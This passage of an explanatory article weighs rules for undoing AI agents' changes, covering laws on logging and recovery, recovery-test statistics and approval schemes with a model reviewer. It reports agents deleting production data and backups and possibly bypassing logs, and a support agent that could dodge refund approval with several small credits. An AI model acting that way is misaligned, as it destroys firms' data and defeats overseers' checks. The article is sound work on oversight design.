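| PocketOS | Nothing if the log is on the deleted volume | Nothing if the agent can bypass it | Data up to the last copy outside the agent's reach |
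| Screenshots | Nothing, and the log keeps the images | Nothing after the upload, but a hold might prevent it | Nothing after the upload, but a block on public repositories might prevent it |

Some failures don't involve a write by an agent. In March 2026, an agent at Meta gave wrong technical advice on an internal forum, and an employee followed it. For about two hours, other employees could see company and user data they weren't authorized to see, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta says nobody mishandled user data. A person made the harmful change, so a rule about agents' backends wouldn't have applied.

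### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems but doesn't require event sourcing. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These are logs of the AI system, and none of the three articles requires anyone to keep the old value of a record that the system changes.

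These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An agent that tidies customer records would probably fall into neither group, though one that assessed sole traders for credit might fall into the first.

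Article 14 comes closest to requiring reversibility. Under it, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The article doesn't specify whether this includes restoring a database after the system has changed it, or how long reversal must remain possible.

Other laws ask for recovery without mentioning agents:

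- The EU's General Data Protection Regulation expects organisations, in proportion to the risk, to be able to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident and to test their security measures regularly.
- The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires backups and periodic tests of restoring them. A firm that restores data with its own systems must use systems separate from the original ones.
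- US rules for electronic records at drug and medical device companies require audit trails and forbid changes that obscure earlier information.

The US rule requires something close to a before-image, and the resilience act addresses the weakness PocketOS discovered, which is that a backup can disappear along with the original. None of these laws prescribes event sourcing or requires every agent action to be reversible.

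### Who could impose a rule

The firm deploying the agents can act soonest, because it decides which tools and passwords they get. Tallam recommends that firms with existing agents start by checking each call just before it takes effect, since every runtime allows that, and add earlier checks where the software permits. Tallam also warns that firms underestimate the work of writing down rules that exist only as habits. The wholesaler's staff may all know to ask the finance manager before raising a credit limit tenfold, but an agent's software can't enforce that rule until someone writes it down.

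An agent platform, the company that supplies the runtime, could reach many firms at once by refusing tools that overstate what they can undo, as L3M does, but it may lose customers to less strict competitors. On the same Terminal-Bench tasks, Claude Code with its permission checks switched off solved 59.5%, and L3M with a shell and no review solved 41.7%. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the difference to L3M's lack of tuning, but a buyer comparing the two would see only the scores. The platform also can't inspect a vendor's storage, so it would have to rely on what the vendor declares.

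A procurement body, such as a government purchasing office, is better placed to influence vendors. Before signing, it could require a vendor to change some records through the API, edit a few of those records by hand, and then reverse only the API changes.

Legislation could bind firms and vendors that buyers cannot persuade, but it is slow, and a rule that named an architecture would be hard to revise. A law requiring permanent event logs would also have to allow for people's right to have their personal data erased.

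### Four possible rules

| Rule | Replit | PocketOS | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event sourcing everywhere | Helps if the agent can't delete the log | Helps if the log is stored elsewhere | No help |
| Event sourcing for new high-stakes systems | Might not cover a trial app | No help, because the system already existed | No help |
| Tested recovery by any means | Checkpoints might pass | A test could reveal that the backups were on the same volume | No help |
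| Approval before irreversible actions | Helps if the deletion counts as irreversible | Helps only if the host enforces it | Helps if someone notices the public destination |

Requiring event sourcing everywhere would cost the most and exclude most vendors' applications. It also wouldn't protect against deletions like those at Replit and PocketOS without a second rule about who can delete the log. That rule would protect an ordinary database with off-site backups almost as well.

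Limiting the requirement to new high-stakes systems is more reasonable, because a new system has no old data to move. If the wholesaler were building its own payments software, it would probably want a full business history for its accountants anyway. But someone would have to define "high-stakes", and the rule would not cover the customer database where the agent made its mistakes.

A rule that requires tested recovery lets a firm use any method that passes the test. The wholesaler might have to show that it can remove an agent's change up to 30 days later without losing other people's edits, using copies that the agent's credentials can't delete. The testers should use every credential the agent could find, because a test through Railway's dashboard would not have revealed that deletions through its API were immediate.

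Such a test has to be large enough to mean something. If a firm's undo fails in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the firm needs n tests in a row without a failure, where:

`(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05`

Showing that the failure rate is below 5% would take 59 tests, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299. A program can run that many on a copy of the customer database in an afternoon. The results would apply only to the kinds of mistake tested, so people other than those who built the undo should help choose them.

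Approval is the only one of the four rules that could have stopped the screenshots or the wholesaler's price offer. Its weakness is that approvers have limited attention. L3M reduces the number of decisions they face by having a second language model review each shell call and discuss it with the agent. A person decides only when the two still disagree, which happened for 2.4% of reviewed calls. Shell calls made up about a quarter of all calls, so a person would see roughly 0.6% of the total, or 60 decisions a day for a company whose agents make 10,000 calls. The review added about 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens without a clear effect on success rates. Eisenach and colleagues don't report how many harmful calls the reviewer let through, which matters more for safety than the extra computation.

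An approver also has to check the right thing. The Straits Times' *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed* reports that an employee of a Singapore food company used an AI tool, not an agent, to write a mass-mailing program. The program showed each recipient the addresses of everyone else in a batch of 1,000, and exposed more than 95,000 addresses in all. The employee had tested it by reading the activity logs, without opening a test email. The company now has at least two people check every bulk email.

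Approval should depend on what an action does, not on the tool's name. Tallam gives the example of a support agent that needs permission for large refunds but could get the same result with several small credits. The architecture therefore requires approval for any action that gives money to a customer, whichever tool the agent uses.

Recovery tests and approval work best together, because the tests can determine which actions need approval. If the wholesaler can reliably restore credit limits and deleted customers, the agent can change credit limits and delete customers without asking. An operation that fails the test would need a person's approval until someone fixed its undo, and a price offer to a customer would always need approval.
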